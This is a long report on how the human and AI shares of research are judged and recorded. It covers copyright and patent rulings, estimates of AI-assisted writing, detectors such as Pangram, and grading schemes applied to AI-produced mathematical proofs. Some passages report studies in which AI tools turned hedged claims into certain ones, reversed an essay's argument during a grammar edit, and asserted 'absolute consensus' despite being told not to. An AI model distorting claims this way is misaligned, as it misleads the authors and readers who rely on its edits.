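Conception earns a patent but not copyright, which protects the words, images or sounds in which somebody expresses an idea and leaves the idea free for anyone to use. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control over an output to make them its authors. Prompts may reflect a "mental conception or idea" (a phrase from the report, quoted by the law firm Finnegan), but they do not control how the system expresses it.

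The U.S. Copyright Office does not treat repeated prompting as authorship either. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the office's comparison of it to "re-rolling" dice, which gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over them. When the office's staff asked Google's Gemini to draw a pipe-smoking cat with glasses, a robe and a Sunday paper, Gemini added an incongruous human hand to hold the paper, The Art Newspaper (2025) reported. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the office also rejects "authorship by adoption", the idea that people become an output's authors by accepting it as their own.

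People can still get copyright by creatively selecting, arranging or modifying AI material, or by giving the AI work of their own that remains perceptible in the output. The copyright then covers only what the human added. Using an AI as an assistant does not affect protection.

The ruling in the best-known court case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, covers only works for which nobody names a human author. Thaler had tried to register a picture with another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human author. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, since he had built and used the machine. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes that the court did not consider this argument because he had failed to raise it in time. Bomboy (2026), in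 *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, reports that the Supreme Court turned down his appeal without comment on 2 March 2026, which left the ruling in place.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* may further clarify how much human direction is enough. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts, according to Mayer Brown (2026), to refine a picture with the image generator Midjourney, and then edited it in Photoshop. The picture won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, but the Copyright Office refused to register it. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's lawyers argue that the effort he put into prompting is irrelevant, and that he could probably have registered his own edits if he had disclaimed the rest. Allen's reply, summarised in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*,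 is that photographers get copyright even when chance shapes the picture. He has a point, since photographers don't control things like the clouds in their pictures. The court had not ruled when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared in July.

### Grading an AI with a test for humans

In the hypothetical paper on rereading, copyright would protect the 2,100 words that the researcher wrote herself, but neither of her ideas. Under the logic of patent law, she would probably get credit for the control, because it was a definite procedure that needed only ordinary skill to run. She would not get credit for the question, because wondering whether rereading helps is only a research plan. That rule may be sensible for inventors, but in science the choice of question often determines the result.

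A more serious difficulty is that both laws set a minimum for human contribution but don't measure the AI's. If the chemist meets the minimum, that doesn't show how much the AI did, because the law treats the AI's ideas as a tool's output. If she doesn't, the AI may have conceived everything, or her records may be too thin to prove her part.

The tests are also all-or-nothing. In 1998 the Federal Circuit considered a 55-claim patent on a surgical instrument. An electronics technician, Young Jae Choi, had contributed to two of the claims, which made him a co-owner of the whole patent, free to license it to the company that its other owner was suing. Graded scales of AI involvement can at least distinguish a contribution to two claims from a contribution to all 55.

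The patent office changed its test in November 2025, although nothing had changed in how chemists or AI systems work. A score based on that test can therefore change because the office has a new director, even when AI has not changed. Patent records will also be biased. Nixon Peabody advises owners to document prompts specific enough to show that the AI merely carried out human instructions. This is prudent advice, but it gives inventors a reason to play down any ideas that came from the AI.

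The most useful idea to borrow is the patent office's 2024 admission that an AI can do what would make a human an inventor. For each contribution by an AI, one can ask whether it would qualify a person as an inventor. By that standard, the AI conceived the molecule when the chemist gave it only a goal, but not when she specified the core and the groups to attach. Patent lawyers already assess inventorship claim by claim, and the same approach would suit a paper with several results.

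Even this version treats an idea as complete if carrying it out takes no more than "ordinary skill", and what counts as ordinary skill can change. A sketch that would once have taken a chemist months of research to carry out may now take an AI an afternoon of routine work. If ordinary skill comes to include using such systems, vaguer ideas could count as complete, and humans would get credit for more of the conception while doing less of it.

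## Writing: who produced the words and who produced the argument

The law can distinguish a text's wording from its ideas, but an AI given a researcher's draft may change both. ICMJE's rule that writing assistance does not qualify a helper for authorship works best if the helper can improve the wording without changing the argument. Whether that happens depends partly on the kind of help.

### Five kinds of help with one passage

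Suppose that the researcher in the invented paper drafts this summary: "Accuracy rised from 61% to 70% when the model reread it's answer. When it copied unrelated text instead, accuracy stayed at 61%. This suggest that rereading may reduce mistakes in arithmetic." An AI could help her in any of these ways:

| Help | What she gives the AI | What the AI returns |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Her draft | "Accuracy rose from 61% to 70% when the model reread its answer. When it copied unrelated text instead, accuracy stayed at 61%. This suggests that rereading may reduce mistakes in arithmetic." |
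| Rephrasing | Her draft | "Rereading raised the model's accuracy from 61% to 70%, whereas copying unrelated text left it at 61%. Rereading therefore reduces mistakes in arithmetic." |
| Drafting from an outline | "Reread: 61 to 70. Copy other text: 61. So it isn't the extra text." | "Rereading raised accuracy from 61% to 70%, but copying unrelated text did not. Extra text alone therefore cannot explain the gain." |
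| Supplying the structure | Her results and conclusion, in no order | "Rereading might help only because the model produces more text. To rule this out, we had it copy unrelated text, and accuracy stayed at 61%. With rereading, it rose to 70%." |
| Supplying the claims | The three percentages | "Rereading raised accuracy from 61% to 70% because the model caught its own slips in carrying digits. Any system that handles numbers should reread its answers." |

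The meaning first changes when the AI rephrases the passage. It dropped "suggests" and "may", so the passage states as fact what the writer had offered as a possibility. When the AI drafted from her outline, it chose almost every word, but the inference about extra text was already in her notes. The draft is more faithful to her argument than the rephrased passage.

The restructured version makes a better case than her draft because it raises the rival explanation before ruling it out. If she had not seen the value of that order, the AI made a substantive contribution. The new order also makes it look as if she planned the control from the start, although she thought of it only after seeing the gain. In the last version, the AI supplied a cause and a recommendation that none of her experiments tested.

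Changes like the lost "may" are common. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on paraphrasing 397 single-sentence scientific findings. Another model judged whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain than the original. Certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. Across all the study's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Human raters agreed only weakly about such changes, so many individual cases are debatable, but the overall direction is fairly clear.

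A model told to correct only the grammar can still change the argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready. After a grammar edit, the essay said the reverse, that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready, without the "perhaps". The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have led them to do more than proofread.

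Telling a model to stay within the evidence only partly prevents overstatement. In a preliminary test on invented paragraphs, *Paper Pilot* (2026) asked models to make cautious text more compelling without going beyond the evidence. Even so, 60–63% of the revisions added unsupported numbers, strengthened comparisons or removed hedges. According to *SciZoom* (2026), hedging words also became 22.8% rarer in published machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed about as common. Other changes in the field could have contributed to the decline in hedging.

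### Estimating AI use from vocabulary

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "underscore", so researchers can estimate how much of a literature has had AI help without identifying which papers did. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) applies this method to 1,194,287 biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025.

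Let *q* be the share of texts that contain a marker word, and *p* the share that would contain it if nobody used AI. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate *p* by extending the trend from 2018–2022. The share of texts with AI help is then at least

(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

In December 2025, for example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The formula gives 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. This is a minimum because it assumes every AI-assisted abstract contains the word. Sets of many marker words give higher minimums, and the researchers take the highest reliable one as their estimate.

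By that method, 53% of abstracts from 2025 had AI help, rising to 68% in December. For full papers, the figures were 77% and 89%, partly because one AI-edited paragraph is enough for a paper to count. When Holzwarth and colleagues compared extracts of equal length from December, they found signs of AI in 68% of discussion extracts and 32% of methods extracts. Authors interpret their results in the discussion, so losing a "may" there can be especially harmful.

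The weak point is *p*, which nobody can observe any more. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) made three assumptions about how astronomers' vocabulary would have changed without AI. Their main estimate for 2025 is 54% of papers, with a statistical error of 8 percentage points either way, but the choice of assumption could add another 26 points. The excess of marker words also more than halved between 2023 and 2026, as authors learned to avoid them. Saad and Ting's model allows for this, but in a simpler count it could look like a fall in AI use.

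Saad and Ting used 392 papers that disclosed using a language model to learn what AI-assisted astronomy looks like. Nearly all the disclosures they found gave grammar, clarity or language editing as the purpose. A paper can therefore show the signs of AI use they measure even if the AI gave only routine assistance. Only 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025 disclosed any use, so the much larger group without disclosures may include heavier uses.

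Estimates depend at least as much on the method as on the field. For Korean journal abstracts from 2026, *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports a lower bound of 33%, but 72% with the estimator of Holzwarth and colleagues. It also reports that light polishing alone could not have produced the vocabulary it found, at least with the prompt and models it tested. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) reports 26.9% for civil engineering abstracts from 2025, using a method that measures only the rise in marker words.

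Another approach is to have a language model produce sample texts and then find the mixture of human and AI vocabulary that best fits the literature. Liang et al. (2025) tested this on collections with a known AI share of up to 25%, and their estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. But the results depend on the samples. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two studies of this type produced estimates of 18% and 35% for computer-science abstracts from early 2024.

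### Classifiers and the choice of threshold

A classifier is a program that judges individual texts. The company Pangram ran its classifiers on about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and on the reviews of those papers. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported the results, which look very different depending on the threshold:

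| Texts | Threshold | Share above it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Any AI involvement | More than 50% |
| Reviews | Fully AI-generated | 21% (15,899 reviews) |
| Papers | More than 10% AI text | 39% |
| Papers | More than 50% AI text | 9% |
| Papers | Fully AI-generated | 1% (199 papers) |

Emi calls 61% of the papers mostly human-written, and the 39% is the remainder. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* defines mostly human-written papers as those with at most 10% AI text. The count of 199 comes from a news report that Downes quotes on his website. A headline about the same papers could therefore give the rate of AI writing as either 1% or 39%.

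A classifier's results also depend on how much text it judges at a time. At another machine-learning conference, the chairs of a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, used Pangram to enforce a rule that humans must write most of the text (NeurIPS (2026)). By default, Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags any window it rates as more than 75% likely to be AI-generated. It flagged every window in 28.2% of the papers and at least half the windows in 70.5%. With windows of about 100 words, it flagged every window in only 2.2% of the papers.

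A few AI-written sentences can flag a long window, so the 28.2% may include papers that humans partly wrote. The 2.2% is also unreliable as a count of fully generated papers, because when the chairs tried the shorter windows on ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, none had all its windows flagged. The chairs settled on the shorter windows with lower thresholds, rejected 178 papers and asked for proof that the authors had done the substantive work on 123 more.

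Pangram's classifiers seem to produce few false positives. Emi reports that on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, the classifier mistook about 1 in 1,000 human texts for lightly AI-edited ones and 1 in 10,000 for heavily AI-edited ones, and never labelled a human review fully generated. These are the vendor's own figures, but the NeurIPS chairs ran a similar check on 159 papers from 2022, and Pangram flagged fewer than half the windows in each one.

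For judging contribution, it matters more whether a detector confuses a human's heavily edited draft with text that an AI wrote from a one-line prompt. Reviews from 2022 can't be used to measure that error rate because they include neither kind of text. The NeurIPS chairs did test some edited text by having GPT-5.5 rework ten passages of about 100 words. Pangram flagged none of the uses that the conference allowed, even when the wording changed substantially. It also never flagged a passage in which the AI had written only the last 20% or less. These results are reassuring for authors who want help with their English, but they also suggest that Pangram could miss an AI-written conclusion, which often falls in the last fifth of a paragraph.

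AI editing affects style differently from AI generation, and not only to a lesser degree. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared about 45,000 human and AI-generated texts with 273,420 human texts that AI had edited. Generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than human ones and used their words more evenly. Edited texts had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than the originals and used their words less evenly. The style features that separated generated from human writing, usually with over 90% accuracy, were much worse at separating edited from human writing.

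*MixDetect* (2026) splits AI editing into scope (how much of the text the AI changed) and intensity (how strongly it changed those parts), then multiplies the two to get the overall amount of editing. The split distinguishes light changes throughout a paper from one rewritten paragraph, but replacing "may reduce" with "reduces" would score low on scope however much it changed the claim.

Reviewers' scores are better evidence of who did the thinking. Emi found that papers received higher scores in reviews with more AI involvement. He argues that the scores should have been the same on average if reviewers had used AI only to express their own opinions. Abdulhai and colleagues put the gap for AI-generated reviews at a full point. Lenient or hurried reviewers may also be more likely to use AI, but it is plausible that many reviewers who used it delegated the judgement along with the wording.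 The ICLR (2026) organisers told the people supervising reviews about a suspected AI review only if two detectors classified it as fully generated, and asked them to treat this as one sign of quality among others.

### Measuring shared information

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, proposed a measure that uses the human's prompt as well as the finished text. It rests on an idea from information theory, that the less probable a text is, the more information it contains. If *x* is the human input, *y* the output and *p* the probability that a language model assigns, then:

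- the information in the output is *I*(*y*) = −log *p*(*y*);
- the information that remains once the input is known is *I*(*y*|*x*) = −log *p*(*y*|*x*);
- the information that input and output share is *I*(*x*;*y*) = *I*(*y*) − *I*(*y*|*x*);
- the human contribution is φ = *I*(*x*;*y*) / *I*(*y*).

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit halves the text's probability. Suppose a model would produce a certain abstract with a probability of 1 in 2²⁰⁰ without a prompt, and 1 in 2⁵⁰ with the human's prompt. The abstract contains 200 bits, of which 50 remain once the prompt is known. The prompt and the abstract share the other 150, so the human contributed 150/200, or 75%.

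In two real conversations with ChatGPT, the human's measured contribution was 92.86% for an editing task and 16.14% for a creative-writing task. Human annotators also compared 1,500 pairs of cases, and their judgments of which had the larger human contribution matched the measure 95.93% of the time. This is weaker support than it sounds, because Xie and colleagues used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They also told the annotators to judge human contribution as a share of information, so the annotators were mostly checking the calculation rather than whether it captures what people mean by contribution.

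Suppose one person pastes in a page of equipment serial numbers and room temperatures and asks an AI to tidy it up. The result contains 1,000 bits, of which only 100 remain once the prompt is known, so the person gets 90% of the credit. Another person types "Add a control that copies unrelated text of the same length", and the AI turns this into a 1,000-bit description of the experiment. A prompt cannot share more information with the output than it contains, so if this one contains 60 bits, its author gets at most 6% of the credit, even though her idea makes the paper publishable. A longer description would reduce her share further. Xie and colleagues confirmed this effect of length by generating texts of different lengths from the same titles.

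The measure can understate the AI's contribution just as badly. If the AI replaced "may reduce" with "reduces", it would add only a few bits, so the human's score would stay high even though the AI had changed the paper's main claim.

When nobody kept the prompt, Xie and colleagues estimate the minimum a human must have contributed. They assume that, given a plausible prompt, the model Llama-3 adds at most 0.55 units of information per token (a word or part of a word). If a 100-token text contains 220 units, at most 55 could have come from the AI, so the human supplied at least 75%. Someone who writes predictable prose without AI can still score close to zero by this method.

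Xie and colleagues acknowledge that informational contribution is not the same as creativity or originality. Their measure works well for distinguishing a polished full draft from an expanded title, which is probably its best use.

### Grading the argument

Many evaluations of AI writing barely test the argument. *NanoResearch* (2026) has an AI judge score papers from 1 to 10 on qualities such as readability, organisation and scientific tone, so a polished paper with a false conclusion could do well. *BioEVAL* (2026) gave models 218 bioengineering papers without their abstracts, had them write new ones, and measured how similar in meaning these were to the originals. That tests whether the models covered the same content, but a model that repeated an author's exaggerations would also do well.

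A stricter test needs experts who know the literature. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, used a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. They gave three AI tools all 102 articles from that review and asked for a critical synthesis. Two experts scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Reviewer A was the lead author of the published review, and reviewer B had not worked on it.

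| Tool | Accuracy (A / B) | Insight (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 / 3.7 | 3.4 / 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 / 3.8 | 3.2 / 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 / 3.6 | 4.2 / 2.5 |

Both experts rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight. But their scores for Claude Code differed by 1.7 points on a five-point scale, which suggests that they understood "insight" differently. Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may also have lowered the scores by penalising unsupported statements without rewarding justified interpretation. Even so, all three tools overstated how much the literature agreed. One wrote of "absolute consensus", although the prompt had forbidden claims of consensus that the articles did not demonstrate.

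A second task separated the words from the argument more clearly by asking the tools to quote each article and classify how it used the term "Spanish plume". Every quotation that Codex and Claude Code gave was accurate. All three tools recognised the 18 articles that discussed the plume in substance. But of the 84 articles that mentioned it only in passing, Codex wrongly classified 79% as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. A review based on those classifications could quote its sources accurately and still exaggerate how much research exists on the subject.

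Earlier tests that Al Kalbani and colleagues summarise produced a wide range of scores:

- Tang et al. (2025) found that at most 52% of the references that language models generated matched a real article.
- Wu et al. (2025) found that the cited sources did not fully support 50–90% of the responses from seven models.
- Zhang et al. (2026) found that GPT-4 Turbo answered eight set questions about journal articles with 86–98% accuracy.
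- Wu et al. (2026) found accuracy between 20% and 88% for three models.

The tasks and models differ too much for a ranking. The first result may already be out of date, since Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented references in the searches they scored or in the three syntheses.

Even a high score for insight would not have shown that the AI found the argument on its own, because the experimenters had supplied the structure and pointed to some of the problems. They had divided the synthesis into ten themes, four of which reflected concerns from the published review, such as the confusion over what "Spanish plume" means. The AI's task was therefore closer to drafting from an outline.

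## Schemes for recording what humans and AI each supplied

A finished paper seldom shows where its argument came from, so several groups have proposed standard ways to record this. Most of the proposals come from mathematics, where AI systems now produce whole proofs and the question, the idea and the checking are fairly easy to tell apart.

### Grading autonomy and significance separately

Feng and colleagues, who built the proof-writing system Aletheia at Google DeepMind, give each of their results two grades. The first is for autonomy:

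- H (primarily human): humans produced the core mathematics, and the AI's part was minor, such as a literature search or a routine proof that the authors could have supplied.
- C (collaboration): humans and AI both contributed something essential.
- A (essentially autonomous): the AI produced the core mathematics without any essential human intervention.

The second grade, for significance, runs from 0 to 4. A level 0 result would suit a student competition or a doctoral exercise, and a level 1 result is new but too slight for a research paper. Level 2 covers anything a respectable journal would publish. Level 3 is for major advances of the kind published in the five leading journals, and level 4 is for once-in-a-generation results, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

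| Significance | H | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | Erdős-652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1 | | | Erdős-1051 |
| 2 | Complexity bounds; arithmetic volumes | Repelling particles; generalised Erdős-1051 | Eigenweights |
| 3 | | | |
| 4 | | | |

The numbered entries are problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia answered four of them on its own, but none of the answers was substantial enough for a research paper. A press release could truthfully say that an AI had autonomously solved problems open for decades, so Feng and colleagues want readers to see both grades. They modelled the scheme on the levels of automation for cars, which need only one axis because a trip is worth the same whether a person or the car drives.

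Someone with the full logs can grade autonomy reasonably well, but Feng and colleagues insist that only experts in the area can grade significance.

The significance axis is deliberately coarse. Level 2 includes most papers that professional mathematicians write, from very minor to extremely influential, because a finer division would start arguments about how to rank human work. An A2 therefore does not mean that an AI has reached the standard of human mathematicians. The two lowest levels also mix significance with novelty. Feng and colleagues gave A0 both to the three easy but new answers in the table and to an answer to Erdős-935 that was already in the literature.

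Grade H is the weakest part of the scheme. Feng and colleagues gave the paper on complexity bounds an H on the grounds that the AI's part was small and the human authors could have supplied it. Yet they also report that Aletheia's bound was significantly better than the one found by the team's number theorist and the colleagues he consulted. The humans' bound was good enough for the paper's application, but nobody knows whether they would have found the better one. The H for the paper on arithmetic volumes is easier to justify, because its authors already had their own proof and replaced it with the AI's only because they liked the AI's more. Feng and colleagues would also give an H if talking to an AI led a mathematician to the key idea without the AI stating it, even if the research would never have happened without that conversation.

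A scale with one axis loses more information. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels of AI use: none, "consultant", "typist", "collaborator" and "research associate", an agent that runs experiments for hours or days while a human steers and audits. The levels are useful for organising a project, as intended, but they don't show how substantive the AI's contribution was. A consultant can suggest the decisive technique in a single reply, while a research associate may spend 20 hours on a search that somebody else designed.

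### Interaction cards

Feng and colleagues supplement the grades with "human-AI interaction cards". Each card lists the humans' and the AI's moves in order and links to the raw prompts and outputs. The eigenweights card is very short. The humans asked for the constants for one family of groups, then for a second and a third, and Aletheia gave a fully correct solution each time.

The card for the generalised Erdős-1051 paper shows who proposed the generalisation and who proved it, which a single C would not. Aletheia solved the original problem. The humans then proved a more general version and asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". Gemini Deep Think, the system on which Aletheia runs, proposed one, with reasons that fell short of a proof. The humans relaxed one of its conditions, proved the result rigorously and found examples showing it was the best possible.

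Cards leave out the attempts that failed. On the card for the paper on repelling particles, the humans ask one hard question and Aletheia replies with an outline that contains the crucial ideas. According to a footnote in the paper, the humans had put the same question to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. Recognising the good outline took mathematical judgement, which the card does not record.

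The card also omits how the problems were chosen. The eigenweights paper came from a broader effort to test AI on research problems, and the AI made no autonomous progress on most of them. This doesn't diminish Aletheia's contribution to the eigenweights, but someone who saw only the card would probably overestimate how often the system succeeds.

Feng and colleagues admit that many projects are too messy to record on a card. For results graded C or A, they suggest that authors at least publish the prompts and outputs containing the AI's essential new insights, though authors would still decide which prompts and outputs those are.

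### One scale for each stage

Chao Tian and Krishna Narayanan propose a more detailed scheme in *From Formulation to Articulation*. It has five scales, two of which deal with checking:

| Scale | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: formulation | Humans gave the AI a specific problem | Humans gave a broad aim, and the AI proposed a subproblem or reformulation that changed the direction | Given only a field, the AI found the question and explained its novelty and significance before anyone chose it | |
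| S: solution | Someone prompted the AI directly, with brief follow-ups at most | Humans and AI repeatedly exchanged ideas, objections and corrections | The AI worked in an automated loop with tools such as code, evaluators or other agents | |
| A: analytical verification | Nobody has completely checked the indispensable reasoning | The authors or their collaborators checked it | An outside expert checked it | A proof assistant such as Lean checked it |
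| N: numerical certification | The proof does not depend on any computation | Simulations, plots or similar evidence support the claim | A rigorous computation, such as an exhaustive check, establishes it | Someone independently repeated that computation, or formally verified it and its link to the theorem |
| T: translation and articulation | The AI wrote the final text with light human direction or review | The authors revised an AI draft | Humans built the exposition or substantially reorganised it | |

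(The letter A here has nothing to do with the A that Feng and colleagues use for autonomy.)

The two checking scales are separate because a proof can score well on one and badly on the other. Tian and Narayanan consider a result only as secure as its weakest essential step. Dimitris Papailiopoulos used coding agents to estimate the capacity of the deletion channel, a model of communication in which some bits vanish without trace. He set the question and steered the agents, which developed the arguments and wrote the manuscript. His code checks the numbers rigorously, which earns an N-2. But he wrote that he did not fully understand the proof, so Tian and Narayanan infer an A-0 for the reasoning that connects those numbers to the theorem.

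The scales can be applied to separate parts of a paper. In a paper by Mahdavifar and Beirami, AI systems produced the proof of the main theorem under high-level direction, while the authors chose the constructions for an extension and interpreted the evidence. Tian and Narayanan put the two parts in separate rows, rating the theorem T-0 and the extension T-2.

Tian and Narayanan classified 24 results in information theory, with AI systems helping to propose the classifications. All 24 are F-0, meaning that humans posed the problem. They recognise that this may partly reflect what authors choose to disclose, since someone who got the question from an AI might prefer not to mention it. The S column is blank for 11 results because the public accounts don't describe in enough detail how people worked with the AI. Nine have no A level either.

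A more detailed scale cannot make up for accounts that lack detail, and the people who give those accounts have something to gain. Journal authors seem to use AI far more than they disclose, but in mathematics the bias can go the other way. Feng and colleagues say mathematicians have "a somewhat perverse incentive" to overstate what an AI did, because doing so brings them publicity.

### Why not a percentage?

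Some organisers have asked for a percentage, which would be simpler. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author, had submitters grade the human and AI shares of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and implementing the experiments, analysing and interpreting the data, and writing. The grade was A if humans did at least 95% of a stage, B if they did most of it, C if the AI did most of it and D if the AI did more than 95%.

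Grading by stage is better than giving one figure for the whole paper, but the submitter still has to decide what to count. In the invented paper on rereading, the researcher could defend a C, a D or an A for the experimental stage. It gets a C if she counts code, because the AI wrote 90% of it, and a D if she counts experiments run, because the AI ran all 24. It gets an A if she goes by the control, the one design decision that settled the result, because she thought of it.

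Tian and Narayanan argue against recording contributions as percentages, partly because measuring by time, text, proof steps, originality or importance gives different numbers, and some of these measures are largely matters of opinion. They also argue that contributions depend on one another. For example, a human may reduce a problem to a simpler one, which allows an AI to prove a lemma that the human then uses to finish the proof.

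Game theory offers a formula for dividing credit in such cases, called the Shapley value. Each contribution's share is the amount it adds to those already made, averaged over every possible order in which the contributions could arrive. In the example, the proof is worthless until all three pieces are there, so the last to arrive adds everything. Each piece comes last in a third of the possible orders, so the AI's lemma gets a third of the credit. But the human supplied the other two pieces, and if they count as one contribution, the AI gets half. The work is the same either way, so the split still depends on an arbitrary choice about how to count the contributions before applying the formula.

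If the lemma takes up half a page of a 40-page paper, the AI's share by page count is about 1%. Tian and Narayanan would still have researchers disclose the lemma prominently if it removed the main obstacle to the theorem, since "its length in the finished paper does not measure its importance". That seems right, but they go too far in calling percentages unnecessary as well as difficult. The share of code an AI typed is well defined, and people can track it over the years as long as they don't treat it as the AI's share of the result.

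Tian and Narayanan's own codes don't capture the lemma either. In a paper on noisy channels, three mathematicians reduced the weak Hellinger inequality to an inequality in three variables, and GPT models contributed substantially to proving that inequality. This work has the codes F-0 for formulation, S-1 for solution and T-2 for articulation. A theorem about entropy has the same three codes, although a model discovered its whole proof under a mathematician's guidance. The two entries differ only in how people verified the results. Readers can learn what the AI supplied only from the written descriptions, which Tian and Narayanan also recommend including.

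### What counted as autonomous in First Proof

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released ten problems that they had solved but not published, as the first round of First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics. They wanted autonomous solutions, in which the AI relied on no human for mathematical ideas or for finding the core of the problem. However, they did not enforce rules or grade the answers in that round, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026).

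Feng and colleagues took a strict approach. They pasted the problems into Aletheia unchanged and used a prompt fixed in advance to check and format the output. But they ran the system twice, with two underlying models. According to the majority of the experts they consulted, one run solved four problems and the other solved five. Taking the better answer to each problem gives six, which they report as the best of two. On one of the six, two of the seven experts disagreed. Choosing the better answer adds no mathematical idea, so it arguably satisfies the definition. But it requires someone who can tell a correct proof from a flawed one, which is much of what First Proof was meant to test.

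OpenAI entered with an internal model. Experts accepted five of its solutions, according to Feng and colleagues, but OpenAI acknowledged that humans had guided the model and did not disclose how. The solutions were not autonomous if someone told the model to try a particular method, but they may have been if someone only told it to write out a step more fully. The definition is clear enough about ideas but much less clear about encouragement, retries and selection.

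For the second batch, the organisers tested and graded four systems themselves between March and June 2026. This removes most of the reliance on self-report and is probably the best solution for a benchmark. It isn't possible in ordinary research, because nobody but the researchers is running the system during the work.

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) suggests assessing the whole workflow and not just the final proof. It proposes that researchers record the versions of the model and tools, the intermediate results, the computing resources, every human intervention and the history of reviews. A reader could then at least see that there were two runs and who chose between them.

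### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the breakdown can happen, even in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth force.

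Tian and Narayanan did not classify this proof, but their scales apply to it easily. The evidence comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

| Scale | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | F-0 | The Clay Institute had published the exact problem |
| Solution | S-2 | About 10,000 agents worked at once, exchanging messages and running code |
| Analytical verification | A-3 | Lean checked a formal version, which GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to produce and verify |
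| Numerical certification | Probably N-0 | OpenAI calls the proof analytical and mentions no computation on which it depends |
| Articulation | Blank | OpenAI released a write-up without saying who wrote it |

We can therefore fill three cells firmly from the public record and a fourth by inference. The S-2 leaves out most of what OpenAI's staff did. They chose which problems to attempt. The official problem can be settled by a proof or a disproof, and they assigned these to separate groups of agents, so no group had to guess the answer. They also set some easier problems, including a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. About 100 agents solved that question in roughly 50 hours. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later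 they used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed these on. The group that found the proof, about 88 hours after the first agents started, had received such guidance.

The result's significance is surely level 4 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, since one of their examples of that level is the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another Millennium problem. The autonomy grade is harder to assign. The prompts drew on the agents' results, so if only mathematical ideas count as essential intervention, the proof is an A4. If human decisions about where 10,000 agents should work and what they should know also count, C4 is at least as plausible. A run without this guidance would have helped settle the grade, but OpenAI does not report one. The first sentence of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*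 (2026) describes the agents as both "autonomous" and under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

A full transcript would not easily solve the problem. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. At ten seconds a message, reading them would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work. In practice an AI would have to summarise them, and people would need a way to check the summary.

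The record also doesn't fully show where the effort began. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises a statement by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. He and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had spent almost a year on related problems. They used Claude and Codex extensively and put all their drafts into Codex. OpenAI started its project after hearing rumours that it later connected to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions, and says he got no answer.

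OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It recognises the pair's priority on a different version of the Euler problem. It also says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Nothing public shows that any of their ideas reached the proof this way, but if one had, every cell in the table would be the same. Feng and colleagues warn of a similar risk, "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training without attribution.

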